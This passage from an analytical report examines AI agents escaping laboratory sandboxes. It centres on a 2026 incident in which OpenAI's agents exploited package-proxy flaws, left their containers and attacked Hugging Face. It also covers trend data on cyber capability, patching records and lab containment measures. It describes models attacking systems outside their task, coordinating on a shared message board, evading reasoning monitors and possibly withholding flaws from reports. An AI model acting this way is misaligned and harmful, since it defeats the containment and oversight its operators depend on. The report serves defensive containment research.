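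OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the text. Wijk and colleagues state that they marked every removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000, and they admit that METR's need for good relations with companies influenced some judgement calls in the drafting. This casts little doubt on the basic sequence of events, but it means that nobody outside OpenAI has publicly established how the agents left their containers on 9 July, which is one of the most important questions for anyone who relies on containers.

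### Were these just badly built sandboxes?

A sceptic could argue that the incident is better evidence about OpenAI's security than about its models. Many agents shared one proxy and one password. Staff saw the message board in May and let a suspicious run continue in June. Some service accounts had far too many rights, and a machine in the research network ran a kernel with a publicly known flaw. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* makes a related point about the Hugging Face attack, that the novelty was in the attacker's speed and autonomy, "not the moves it makes".

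JFrog's account partly supports the sceptic. According to its release notes, as quoted by ToolsLib, the flaws could lead to a critical attack if chained together when Anonymous Access, a setting that lets people use the proxy without logging in, is on. The setting is off by default, and JFrog advises against it on production systems. OpenAI hasn't explicitly said that it had turned the setting on, but it probably was on, because OpenAI's table of events records agents obtaining access tokens anonymously on 9 July, and parts of the rebuilt proxy were readable without a login. One possible reason is that the agents still had to install packages after OpenAI took away their shared credential on 5 and 6 July. If so, fixing the first hole helped create the conditions for the second, though this is a guess.

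An operator can't patch a flaw that nobody has reported. JFrog calls the flaw that OpenAI reported "a genuine zero-day unknown to the world", so a laboratory that had installed every available update would still have been running a vulnerable proxy. The flaw of 26 June didn't depend on Anonymous Access, because the agents exploited it with a valid credential. In less than three weeks, agents repeatedly found new flaws in the same product, including after a rebuild meant to keep them out. This fits the view that software flaws are dense much better than the view that they are sparse, at least for a large commercial program that does many jobs.

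JFrog is more optimistic because the repair was fast. It says OpenAI was running a "fully patched system" less than two days after the first security event. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's dates. If the first event was the agents' takeover of the proxy on 26 June, the rebuild came more than nine days later. If it was the security incident that OpenAI opened on 5 July, the rebuild took only hours, but it fixed only the known flaws, and agents found and exploited others in the rebuilt proxy on 8, 9 and 13 July.

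The sceptic's argument about design is stronger than the one about maintenance. OpenAI could have downloaded the packages in advance and given the agents no live proxy, as the NCSC later recommended in August for particularly risky work. An agent that couldn't reach Artifactory couldn't have exploited a zero-day in it. The incident is therefore strong evidence that models can find their own way out of a sandbox connected to a complicated service, which is a common and convenient design. It is much weaker evidence that they can escape from a virtual machine with no network.

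The evidence also doesn't support the conclusion in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) that the best models without extra guardrails "will find an exploit if there is one to be found". Tens of thousands of agents took part in the tests, and most never appeared on the message board. OpenAI mentions various failed attacks, and several agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol got into Hugging Face's systems only as far as their stolen credentials allowed. JFrog says that the whole chain of events took 3 million GPU-hours. Few criminals could afford such a search, but a laboratory routinely provides that much computing to its own agents.

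The models' willingness to attack outside systems mattered as well as their skill. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI repeated ExploitGym tests with the instructions and software that its customers' agents normally have, and found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure outside the task could fall by a factor of more than 100. That is a large improvement if it holds up in other settings. Applied crudely to the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, however, it would still leave about seven, and the first of them to find a way out could have told the rest on a shared message board.

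## Trend studies: does the skill rise with general capability, and how fast

The agents that escaped at OpenAI in July 2026 ran on models that hadn't existed a year earlier. To judge whether current sandboxes will contain next year's models, a laboratory has to estimate how fast hacking skill is growing and why. If the skill comes mainly from specialised training, a laboratory could leave that training out, but if it comes with general ability, any laboratory that trains a more capable model will also make it better at hacking.

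### How to estimate a cyber time horizon

A cyber time horizon is the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long a human expert would take. This measure partly avoids the problem of saturated benchmarks. METR uses the same kind of measure for software work. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), which projects METR's horizons forward, notes that a horizon is not the time an agent can work unattended.

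AISI starts from a set of self-contained tasks in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness. It timed human experts on over a third of them and asked experts to estimate the rest. Each model then gets a simple agent program and at most 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI fits a logistic curve to the results, which in its usual form is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b).

Here t is the time a human needs for a task, P(t) is the model's chance of success, h is the task length at which that chance is 50%, and b measures how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the value of t at which P(t) is 0.8. If b is 1, it is a quarter of the 50% horizon. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

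AISI prefers to report the 80% level, which is sensible for judging how far a model can work alone. But it is a strict standard for escape risk, because a single success is enough for a model to escape.

### How fast the horizon is growing

AISI fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each date. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon doubles every 8 months, which is about 2.8-fold growth a year. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, or about 5.9-fold growth a year.

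Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, made a separate estimate from 291 tasks with the help of ten security professionals. The firm found that AI offensive cyber capabilities had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

| Estimate | Kind of task | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
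|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | Cyber | 8 months | 2.8-fold |
| AISI, February 2026 | Cyber | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold |
| Lyptus, since 2019 (The Decoder) | Cyber | 9.8 months | 2.3-fold |
| Lyptus, since 2024 (The Decoder) | Cyber | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold |
| METR's data, since late 2024 (AISI) | Software | 4.2 months | 7.2-fold |

The difference between doubling times of 8 months and 4.7 months matters a great deal when planning a sandbox. Suppose b is 1, a model has an 80% horizon of two hours, and an expert would need 64 hours to find and exploit the easiest flaw in the sandbox. The model's chance of success in one attempt is then about 11%. For a model released a year later, it would be 26% on the slower trend and 42% on the faster one. These estimates hold only if the curve applies to tasks far longer than anyone has tested and the sandbox has such a flaw.

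Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends by a wide margin. AISI can't say by how much, because it has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth too once AISI removed the token limit. With so few failures, AISI can't estimate where the models' ability runs out. It also has few human timings for these tasks. The estimate of 4.7 months is fairly stable, since leaving out any single model only moves it to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

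The token limit lowers the measured growth rate. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, repeated the estimate with up to 50 million tokens per task. With the larger budget, the best models' horizon rose from roughly two hours to 14, and the trend for models from the past year was about 60% steeper. That increase would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about 2.9 months, or 17-fold growth in a year. This conversion is rough because AISI measured the steeper slope over a different period, and 14 hours is longer than any task in the set it described in May.

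AISI's blog had listed no newer horizon estimate by late November. AISI's later evidence comes from harder practice targets, mainly the company network without a planted attack route that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over. AISI calls this network Zero Energy and spent five months building it. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the first attempt, and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

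Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. The misconfigured router may explain part of the surprise, but GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, so the newer models were clearly better. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* reports that AISI said in December it had no evidence that the acceleration would slow down, which is weaker than having evidence that it will continue.

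### Comparison with general measures

METR's software horizon is the closest measure of general capability. AISI calculates that it has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4.0 months with Mythos Preview included, close to the cyber doubling time. The similarity suggests that the two trends may share a cause, but software engineering overlaps so much with hacking that it is a poor measure of general ability.

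The horizons are harder to compare than their growth rates because they come from different tasks, reverse engineering and ordinary programming, timed with different experts. A model could have a two-hour horizon on one set of tasks and a ten-hour horizon on the other only because one set suits models better. The two groups also test different selections of models. METR's measure has a similar ceiling, and *The Customer Is the Builder* follows the source's practice of leaving out models with a 50% horizon above 16 hours.

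Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score, covering mathematics and general knowledge as well as programming. The score is in points on a scale that Epoch chose, and a point doesn't correspond to a fixed number of hours. A steady rise in points can therefore accompany an exponential rise in time horizons, so a straight line for the index and an upward curve for hacking horizons don't show that hacking skill is improving faster than general capability.

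A cruder comparison uses the scores of successive models on both kinds of test. *OpenAI's new Astra model can code better*, in The Indian Express, gives OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and Irregular tested the same two models on hacking tasks.

| Test | Kind of skill | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 | Using a computer | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Software and system set-up | 37.3% | 57.9% |
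| ExploitBench | Exploiting known flaws | 78.5% | 100% |
| Irregular, single challenges | Finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Irregular, single challenges | Evasion | 51% | 52% |

Most scores rose together, as they would if hacking skill improved with general ability. But evasion scores hardly changed, and an agent would need evasion to stay outside its sandbox for long. Astra may also have recalled old flaws when it was tested on ExploitBench.

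OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, a general-purpose model, beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, and by 9 points on scientific work in a terminal. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that it ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts on recent flaws in Chrome and its JavaScript engine, against 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. That 22-point gain is much larger than the other two, but a small improvement in skill can move a score a long way when it is near 50%, so these results don't establish that hacking skill rose faster.

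Comparing two or three OpenAI models can't show what caused differences in their hacking skill, because OpenAI changed their size, training and efficiency all at once. A better test would score many models on general and cyber tasks, then check how much models with equal general scores differ at hacking.

### General ability, security training or computing effort

Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic gave Mythos Preview no security-specific training. If so, its hacking skill is a by-product of more general training. Outsiders can't check the claim without seeing the training data. The two kinds of training are also hard to separate, because a model that learns to debug C programs learns much of what it needs to find memory errors.

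GPT-5.5's results make it more believable that the skill rises with general capability. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on AISI's expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. GPT-5.4 scored 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 48.6%. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI thinks the recent gains are not limited to one family of models. Two rival companies reached almost the same level within weeks of each other. A shared improvement in programming and long tasks is a simpler explanation than both companies adding security training at the same time, though that is also possible.

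Security training clearly helps too, and OpenAI's newer version of ExploitGym, which includes specialised models from two generations, gives some idea of how much. The general model GPT-6 Astra scored about ten points higher than the previous generation's specialist, GPT-5.6-Cyber, and security training added another six points for GPT-6 Cyber. This suggests that specialised training brings a given level of skill forward by some months. A laboratory that skipped it would probably reach the same level with its next general model or the one after.

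Other kinds of training can matter as much. The internal model behind about 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI had trained it for persistence and collaboration. Those traits help in any long project, including an attack where agents have to try hundreds of wrong guesses and learn from each other's findings. Each model's share of the attack also depends on how many agents OpenAI ran on it, so the 95% is not a clean comparison. Still, it suggests that a company could make its models better at escaping without teaching them anything about security.

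OpenAI's capture-the-flag scores from 2025 point the same way. They rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. A rise in general ability is unlikely to have nearly tripled the score in three months. The newer model was from OpenAI's programming line, so training for long programming jobs is a likelier cause.

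AISI held the token budget and the agent program constant when it measured the original trend of 4.7 months, so any gain must come from the models. The budget does affect how much of the skill a test measures. AISI found that a task that takes a person ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. Agents solved about 8% of its cyber tasks only when they had a budget of 10 million tokens or more.

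Older models got little from extra tokens because they lost track of their work or couldn't recover from a failed step. Since November 2025, AISI has found that recent models make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger. Extra computing therefore multiplies a model's existing skill, and does so by more in newer models. AISI thinks the gains are greatest where an agent can check its own work, for example by running an exploit. On a medical benchmark, where agents have no such check, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

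Shi and colleagues found a smaller benefit from extra time on CyberGym-E2E. Raising the time limit from 30 to 60 minutes improved success substantially, and raising it to 90 helped less. But they tested budgets of $1 to $10 per task, far below the $168 of a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy. Their result and AISI's can both be right, because each tenfold increase in tokens may add a similar amount to the success rate while each extra half hour adds less than the one before.

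General ability, particularly at programming and long tasks, seems to account for most of the rise, but gains in it don't improve every result. AISI notes that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks. GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.7 both did worse than their predecessors on tests described earlier, at least partly because they gave up.

### OpenAI's own thresholds

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities, has a High and a Critical level for cybersecurity. In December 2025, OpenAI warned that its next models might reach High, the level at which a model could help with complex intrusions or with developing zero-day exploits. It released the first model it treated as High in February 2026. About seven months later, on 1 September, OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as its first Critical model in *Path to Astra*.

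A model is Critical if it can find zero-days of all severity levels in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and develop working exploits for them without human intervention. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. The first ability is close to what an agent needs to leave a well-maintained sandbox.

OpenAI's evidence included the browser attack that ran commands on the host, and a chain of new flaws that gave an ordinary user administrator rights on a hardened operating system. Astra also found and used two zero-days while OpenAI tested it on 20 other flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. These results are serious, but the published examples concern a browser and an operating system, which are not obviously "many" systems.

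Irregular was more cautious about the same model. It found that Astra could consistently exploit high-impact flaws in a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. The two assessments may use "hardened" differently. A browser with its normal defences on is hardened compared with most software, but Irregular's hardest targets may have had more layers of defence. OpenAI sets, tests and judges its own thresholds, so Critical is best read as the company's decision that the model needs its strictest safeguards. Irregular's result seems the better guide to what the model could not do.

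By mid-November OpenAI had also rated a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, as Critical for hacking skill. OpenAI sells it for everyday work at a quarter of GPT-6.2 Astra's price per token. GPT-6.2 Sol ran its own code in 50.5% of attempts on the recent browser flaws, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra reached the High level for AI self-improvement but GPT-6.2 Sol did not. A model can therefore reach Critical hacking skill without reaching High for self-improvement.

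### How far behind open-weight models are

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's filters or monitoring. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two such models with closed ones. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, performed about as well on short cyber tasks as the best closed models of February 2026. On longer network attacks, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. Lyptus had estimated a lag of 5.7 months.

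With a doubling time of 4.7 months, a lag of four to seven months means the closed models' horizons are about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the open models'. The open models were also cheaper. A network attack with 100 million tokens cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. However, DeepSeek's model did not get as far as the older Claude Sonnet 4.5.

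The average lag may not hold for the large jump of spring 2026. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places it significantly below the newest leading models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it was still better than GLM-5.2. The article suggests that the gap with the leading models may be due to distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Distillation would pass on less hacking skill if the stronger model refuses to write exploits, so the lag could be longer for exploits than for ordinary work.

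Help Net Security reports that the NCSC expects open models to match Astra's hacking skill during 2027, based on a lag of four to six months. An escaped agent with enough stolen computing power could download such a model and use it to continue the attack, so cutting the agent's connection to its own model might not stop it.

### At what level of general ability the route opens

The level of general ability needed to escape a sandbox depends on the sandbox. The models of 2025 could escape by exploiting misconfigurations. Large numbers of agents broke through the package proxy in July 2026, and by autumn models had escaped virtual machines in OpenAI's controlled tests. No model up to and including GPT-6.2 Astra had solved the 15 hardest of Irregular's challenges, in which the targets were fully protected.

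All of this happened while the models were still below human level in much ordinary work. GPT-6 Astra failed 42% of the tasks on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in the same month that OpenAI rated it Critical, though some of those tasks would defeat many people too. So a model with well below human general ability appears able to escape a badly configured sandbox. Escaping a sandbox that depends on a complicated networked service appears to require expert skill in finding vulnerabilities, but general ability can still be somewhat below human level. Babcock and colleagues expected light containment to fail against a superintelligence, and part of it has failed against much weaker models. The ability needed to escape a small, fully patched sandbox with no network is unknown and could be far above that of human experts.

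The sceptics' best objection is that the trend comes from targets that nobody is actively defending. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the NCSC, who warned that the Zero Energy result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. Irregular's flat evasion scores support his warning. However, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra, in some tests, at evading monitors that read its written reasoning, and Haigh himself thought that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

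A second objection is that an exponential fit assumes harder tasks differ only in length. A horizon measures how long a solvable task can be, but some sandboxes may contain no flaw that lets an agent out, and a longer horizon would not make escape from them possible. AISI itself calls its fit neither a prediction nor a law. The objection is strongest for small, carefully checked barriers such as seL4 and weakest for large programs such as Artifactory.

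Skill also matters less if a model doesn't use it to escape. OpenAI built decoy targets around the hardest ExploitGym tasks to see whether models would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of tests, while GPT-6 Astra never did. AISI's supply-chain simulations gave the opposite ranking. Astra may have recognised OpenAI's decoys as a test, or the two set-ups may have given it different incentives to misbehave. Until testers know which explanation is right, a laboratory can't assume that more skilled models will be less willing to use their skill to escape.

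## Records of patching since AI began to find flaws in bulk

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws and fix them before an agent exploits them. If they fix flaws faster than better models find new ones, this route out of a sandbox should gradually close. The 2026 records are a fair guide to how many flaws people have found, but a much poorer guide to how many are left.

### More than 100,000 published flaws

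Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs* that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new CVE entries for 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had counted 97,664 by the next morning. Both figures are more than double the 48,150 that CVE.ICU counted for all of 2025.

Forecasters expected a much smaller rise. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, initially thought the most likely total was about 59,000 (Computer Weekly, *CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year*, 2026). In June it raised its forecast to about 66,000 (Help Net Security, *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000*, 2026). Publication has since sped up. Google's figures imply about 61,000 disclosures from January to August. If that count is comparable with VulnCheck's, another 39,000 followed in the next ten and a half weeks, or about 16,000 a month.

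Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI search. Some of it comes from GitHub and VulnCheck expanding their cataloguing and adding old records. On the other hand, cloud companies often fix flaws in their own services without requesting a CVE number. The total is therefore good evidence that discovery has sped up, but only a rough measure of how much.

Software companies find many of these flaws in their own products. Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026) reports that Oracle's July update fixed 1,449 vulnerabilities, up from 309 a year earlier. A Chrome update fixed 433, up from 11, and Google itself had reported 401 of the 433.

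### How many of them attackers use

Exploitation matters more to most organisations than disclosure. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) examined both. According to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), Google saw monthly disclosures rise from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, but attackers used only 0.23% of the year's flaws.

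That share is small, but the number of exploited flaws has grown. Google recorded 141 in eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The 127 are equal to 0.26% of CVE.ICU's total for 2025, so exploitation has roughly kept pace with disclosure. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that the growth came mainly from attackers quickly exploiting high-risk flaws. Zero-days rose only from eight a month to 11. Google suggests that attackers may find it easier to use AI to work out what a patch fixed than to search for new flaws.

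Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026) reports that VulnCheck puts the share of flaws that are exploited at about 1.4%, which is six times Google's estimate. The two probably count exploitation differently. VulnCheck added 1,363 flaws to its list of exploited flaws this year, and some of those may be older ones that attackers only recently started using.

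Criminals prefer flaws in products that many victims expose to the internet, so neither percentage is an estimate of how many flaws would help an agent escape. OpenAI's agents exploited far more flaws in the Linux kernel alone than the 141 that Google saw attackers use in all software.

The flaws that AI finds also seem to be more serious than average. Half of those that Google identified as probably AI-discovered let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of the others. Google rated 39% of the probable AI discoveries low risk and 58% medium risk, compared with 69% and 28% of other flaws. About 3% of each group was rated above medium, so the difference is between the low and medium ratings. Google thinks this is mostly because people point their AI agents at infrastructure and at code that guards privileges. Sandboxes consist largely of such code.

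Google also counted over 1,500 flaws disclosed this year in AI-related software. Half were in frameworks that coordinate agents and their tools. Another 212 were in software that runs models and answers requests to them. Nearly a quarter of those 212 came from access points that require no login or from server-side request forgery, the class of flaw that OpenAI's agents used to reach the internet in May. A laboratory may well run such software close to its agents.

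### Patching time and attacking time

A published fix protects a system only once its operator installs it. Verizon, a telecoms company that studies data breaches every year, examined how 13,000 organisations handled flaws that the US government lists as known to be exploited. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that the median time to fully patch one of these flaws was 43 days, up from 32 the year before, and that organisations had fully fixed 26% of them, down from 38%.

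Verizon's data end in October 2025, before the AI surge, so AI can't have caused the slowdown. Verizon attributes the slowdown to the rising number of flaws, which has since risen much further. According to IT Brew's *3 stats from Verizon’s DBIR reveal a patching problem*, Verizon's lead author, Alex Pinto, thinks advice to patch faster is no longer useful because doing so is "impossible" at this volume. He recommends measures that limit what an attacker can reach, such as network segmentation. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026) gives a later and worse estimate, a median of 87 days to patch known exploited flaws.

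Estimates of how long attackers need vary even more. VulnCheck's median time from publication to first exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. The security company Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation starts within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). Recorded Future, another security company, puts the average at 24 hours, down from 72 hours in 2025. These companies evidently measure different sets of flaws, but the two that compared 2025 with 2026 both found that attackers had become faster.

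The gap between 43 days and a week is bad for ordinary companies. For a laboratory, it matters more how its patching time compares with the time its own agents need to exploit a flaw. An agent doesn't have to wait for news of a flaw if it can find the flaw itself. It may also be able to learn about a flaw from the patch, even without internet access. If it can download packages through a proxy, it could compare a new version of a program with the old one running in its sandbox, much as Google suspects attackers are doing.

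### The PHP flaws of October 2026

In August 2026, the security firms Calif and Wiz found two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind roughly 70% of websites. They had help from an OpenAI project called Patch the Planet. The flaws were memory errors that could let an outsider take over a web server without logging in, and they affected every PHP version released in the past decade. According to Bloomberg Opinion, signs of the problem had been visible since 2024, but nobody understood how serious it was until AI helped analyse it.

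The PHP Foundation released patches on 21 October. On 17 October, one of the decoy servers, called honeypots, that Amazon runs to attract attackers had already recorded an exploitation attempt. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* reports that Amazon doesn't know how the attacker learned of the flaws. Somebody may have leaked them, or the attacker may have found them independently. It is also unclear whether the attempt would have worked on a real server.

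Information about the flaws leaked during the last day before the official patch, according to a timeline in Fastly's *PHP2Shell* based partly on the PHP Foundation's review. The flaws' CVE numbers began to circulate online on the afternoon of 20 October. That evening Calif accidentally published a video of its exploit working. Early the next morning, scanning tools named after the flaws appeared in Fastly's traffic, and another company published software containing the fix more than six hours too soon. More than 100 internet addresses had used such tools by the time the official patch came out.

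Mass break-ins didn't follow, at least at first. More than 34.4 million PHP installations were still vulnerable on 23 October, according to Root.cz's *Miliony pokusů o zneužití chyby PHP2Shell, úspěšné napadení zatím nikdo nepotvrdil*. Attackers made millions of attempts, but SC Media's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that by 26 October nobody had seen reliable exploitation across many kinds of server. Part of the reason, according to a researcher quoted in TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026), was address randomisation, which meant that an exploit written for one server rarely worked on another.

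The first confirmed victims were Palo Alto Networks firewalls. Their management pages ran on PHP, which few of their owners would have thought about. In attacks that began on 23 October, two days after the patch, hackers combined the PHP flaws with a Linux kernel flaw that had been public since May. They took full control of 24 firewalls and one internal server, according to Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on*. TechRadar's *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers* (2026) reports that they went from the first request to lasting control in under 15 minutes.

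The firewalls in this case are the most worrying for containment, because a laboratory's firewall may be what keeps an agent off the internet. An agent inside the network could attack the firewall's management page if the operator had left that page within reach. Hacktron, a company that sells AI security tools, reports that leading models adapted the PHP exploit to a new target in hours, while the open models it tested failed. The need to adapt exploits held back mass attacks, and models like those a laboratory tests seem to be good at adapting them.

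Even a laboratory that installed the fix as soon as it was released would have been vulnerable for at least seven weeks after the flaws were discovered. Any other capable model could have found the same flaws in that time.

### Signs that defenders are catching up

In his weekly note of 8 November, Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, passed on a claim that fixes were now arriving faster than new reports. Some coverage repeated this as if it applied to the whole kernel, but LinuxStans' *Linux 7.4-rc2* makes clear that the claim came from Alexei Starovoitov and concerned only BPF, which he helps maintain. BPF is the part of the kernel that runs small programs supplied from outside it. Torvalds gave no counts and said that "most other areas haven't reached that point yet", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* (2026), but he thought this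 might be starting to change.

BPF may be ahead because of practices that other software projects could copy. Developers have used AI to review changes to BPF for some time, which catches mistakes before they enter the kernel. Many of Starovoitov's fixes also come with an automatic test that detects the flaw if a later change brings it back.

Firefox is the other hopeful example. Since its large clean-up with Mythos Preview, Mozilla has also fixed more than 60 findings from GPT-6 Cyber, according to Hardwareluxx's *OpenAI meldet 948 Wege zu Root-Rechten unter Linux* (2026). Many of the flaws being removed from such programs are years old, and attackers can never use one that has been removed. Bloomberg Opinion's editors consider "guarded optimism" the right response and think defenders have at least a temporary advantage.

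In June, FIRST found that the urgent patching workload had stayed flat, because attackers were using, or would probably soon use, only a small share of the additional flaws. Google's later figures make this look somewhat too optimistic. In the first eight months of 2026, attackers exploited 75 flaws that Google rates high risk, compared with 28 in all of 2025.

### Signs that they are not

The Linux patches show how far repair can lag behind discovery. Ten days into OpenAI's October search, 61 of the 948 exploitable flaws had already been patched and developers had prepared fixes for another 43, or 11% in total. OpenAI has reported 304 of the most critical findings to the maintainers with proposed patches, and says it is working on the rest. The maintainers may have caught up considerably since then, but anyone who could repeat the search would have had hundreds of working exploits in the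 meantime.

OpenAI considers automatic patch-writing "essential" at this rate of discovery, according to ITPro. But in Zhang, Park and colleagues' study of DARPA's contest, more than a third of the AI-written patches that passed every automatic test were wrong.

Patches can also break things or introduce new flaws. In May, Torvalds objected to developers submitting minor AI-found fixes late in a release cycle. He warned that even a trivial fix could cause a problem, Kundu reports in *Linus Torvalds is fed up with AI-generated bug reports*. Torvalds also complained of "enormous duplication" because people were finding the same bugs with the same tools.

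In November, outages hit Microsoft, the US air traffic authority, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA) within about a week, and several officials blamed hurried patching. The link is best supported for the NSA outage, which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed directly to patches for PHP, according to HeadTopics' *String of tech outages hits Microsoft, FAA, United, JPMorgan, Apple, Marriott*. Microsoft traced its outage partly to a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer, according to WSOC-TV's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026). It isn't publicly known whether that fix was related to security. Herbert Lin of Stanford University told the Los Angeles Times, in *‘It’s not fine’* (2026), that nobody yet knows whether the failures share a cause. Even if most of them don't, operators who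 fear an outage may install patches more slowly.

People are using AI to write new software faster than ever. FIRST points out that AI assistants produce many throwaway applications whose flaws never appear in any catalogue. An AI laboratory probably has a lot of such code in its test set-ups, where a single mistake can let an AI system out of its sandbox.

Both readings could be right about different software. Heavily used programs with many skilled maintainers may be running short of flaws that current models can find. That seems much less likely for neglected programs, commercial products that their owners search less, and new code.

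### Scanning one's own sandbox first

A laboratory can patch much faster than the companies in Verizon's study. Its sandboxes are temporary, so staff can build each new one from updated software. A faulty update delays a test, whereas at an airline it could ground planes. The laboratory can write its own fix for an open-source component on the day it finds a flaw, without waiting for the maintainers. It usually has to wait for the vendor to fix a commercial product, and disconnecting the product is the safest response until then.

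Fast patches help only if operators install them. The kernel flaw that OpenAI's agents exploited on 19 July was already public, and updating the kernel promptly would probably have blocked that step. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI has since used GPT-6 Cyber to look for flaws in its own systems, including its model-training infrastructure.

Scanning the sandbox with the strongest released model and fixing the flaws it finds should protect a laboratory against other copies of that model, if the scan is about as thorough as the agents' own search would be. Such a scan could be expensive, since JFrog estimated that the July escape took 3 million GPU-hours of computing. But the laboratory, unlike the agents, can read every configuration file and pool the results of every search.

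But the model under test is usually newer and may find what the older one missed. Several generations of leading models had already searched Firefox when GPT-6 Cyber found 81 more high-severity flaws. OpenAI's July search of Linux produced 166 exploits, so it produced none for at least 782 of the 948 flaws exploited in October. The larger October budget explains part of the difference, and some of the flaws may have been in code written since July. Still, a laboratory that had relied on the July search would have left most of these flaws unpatched.

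The laboratory could have the new model scan the sandbox before testing begins. But scanning means running the untested model, so the scan needs stronger containment than the later tests. For example, the laboratory could run the model on dedicated hardware with no network, give it only source code, and have staff act on its findings. The model would have fewer ways to confirm its guesses, so it would miss some flaws, but the remaining danger would be smaller.

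Even then, a laboratory would have to repeat the scan on intermediate versions of the model, because models acquire hacking skill during training, when they often already have tools. OpenAI's agents first reached the internet during training runs. The model might also leave a useful flaw out of its report, by mistake or on purpose. Staff could plant a few flaws to see if it reports them, or compare its findings with those of another company's model, but neither check would rule out an omission.

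### Data that would show the supply shrinking

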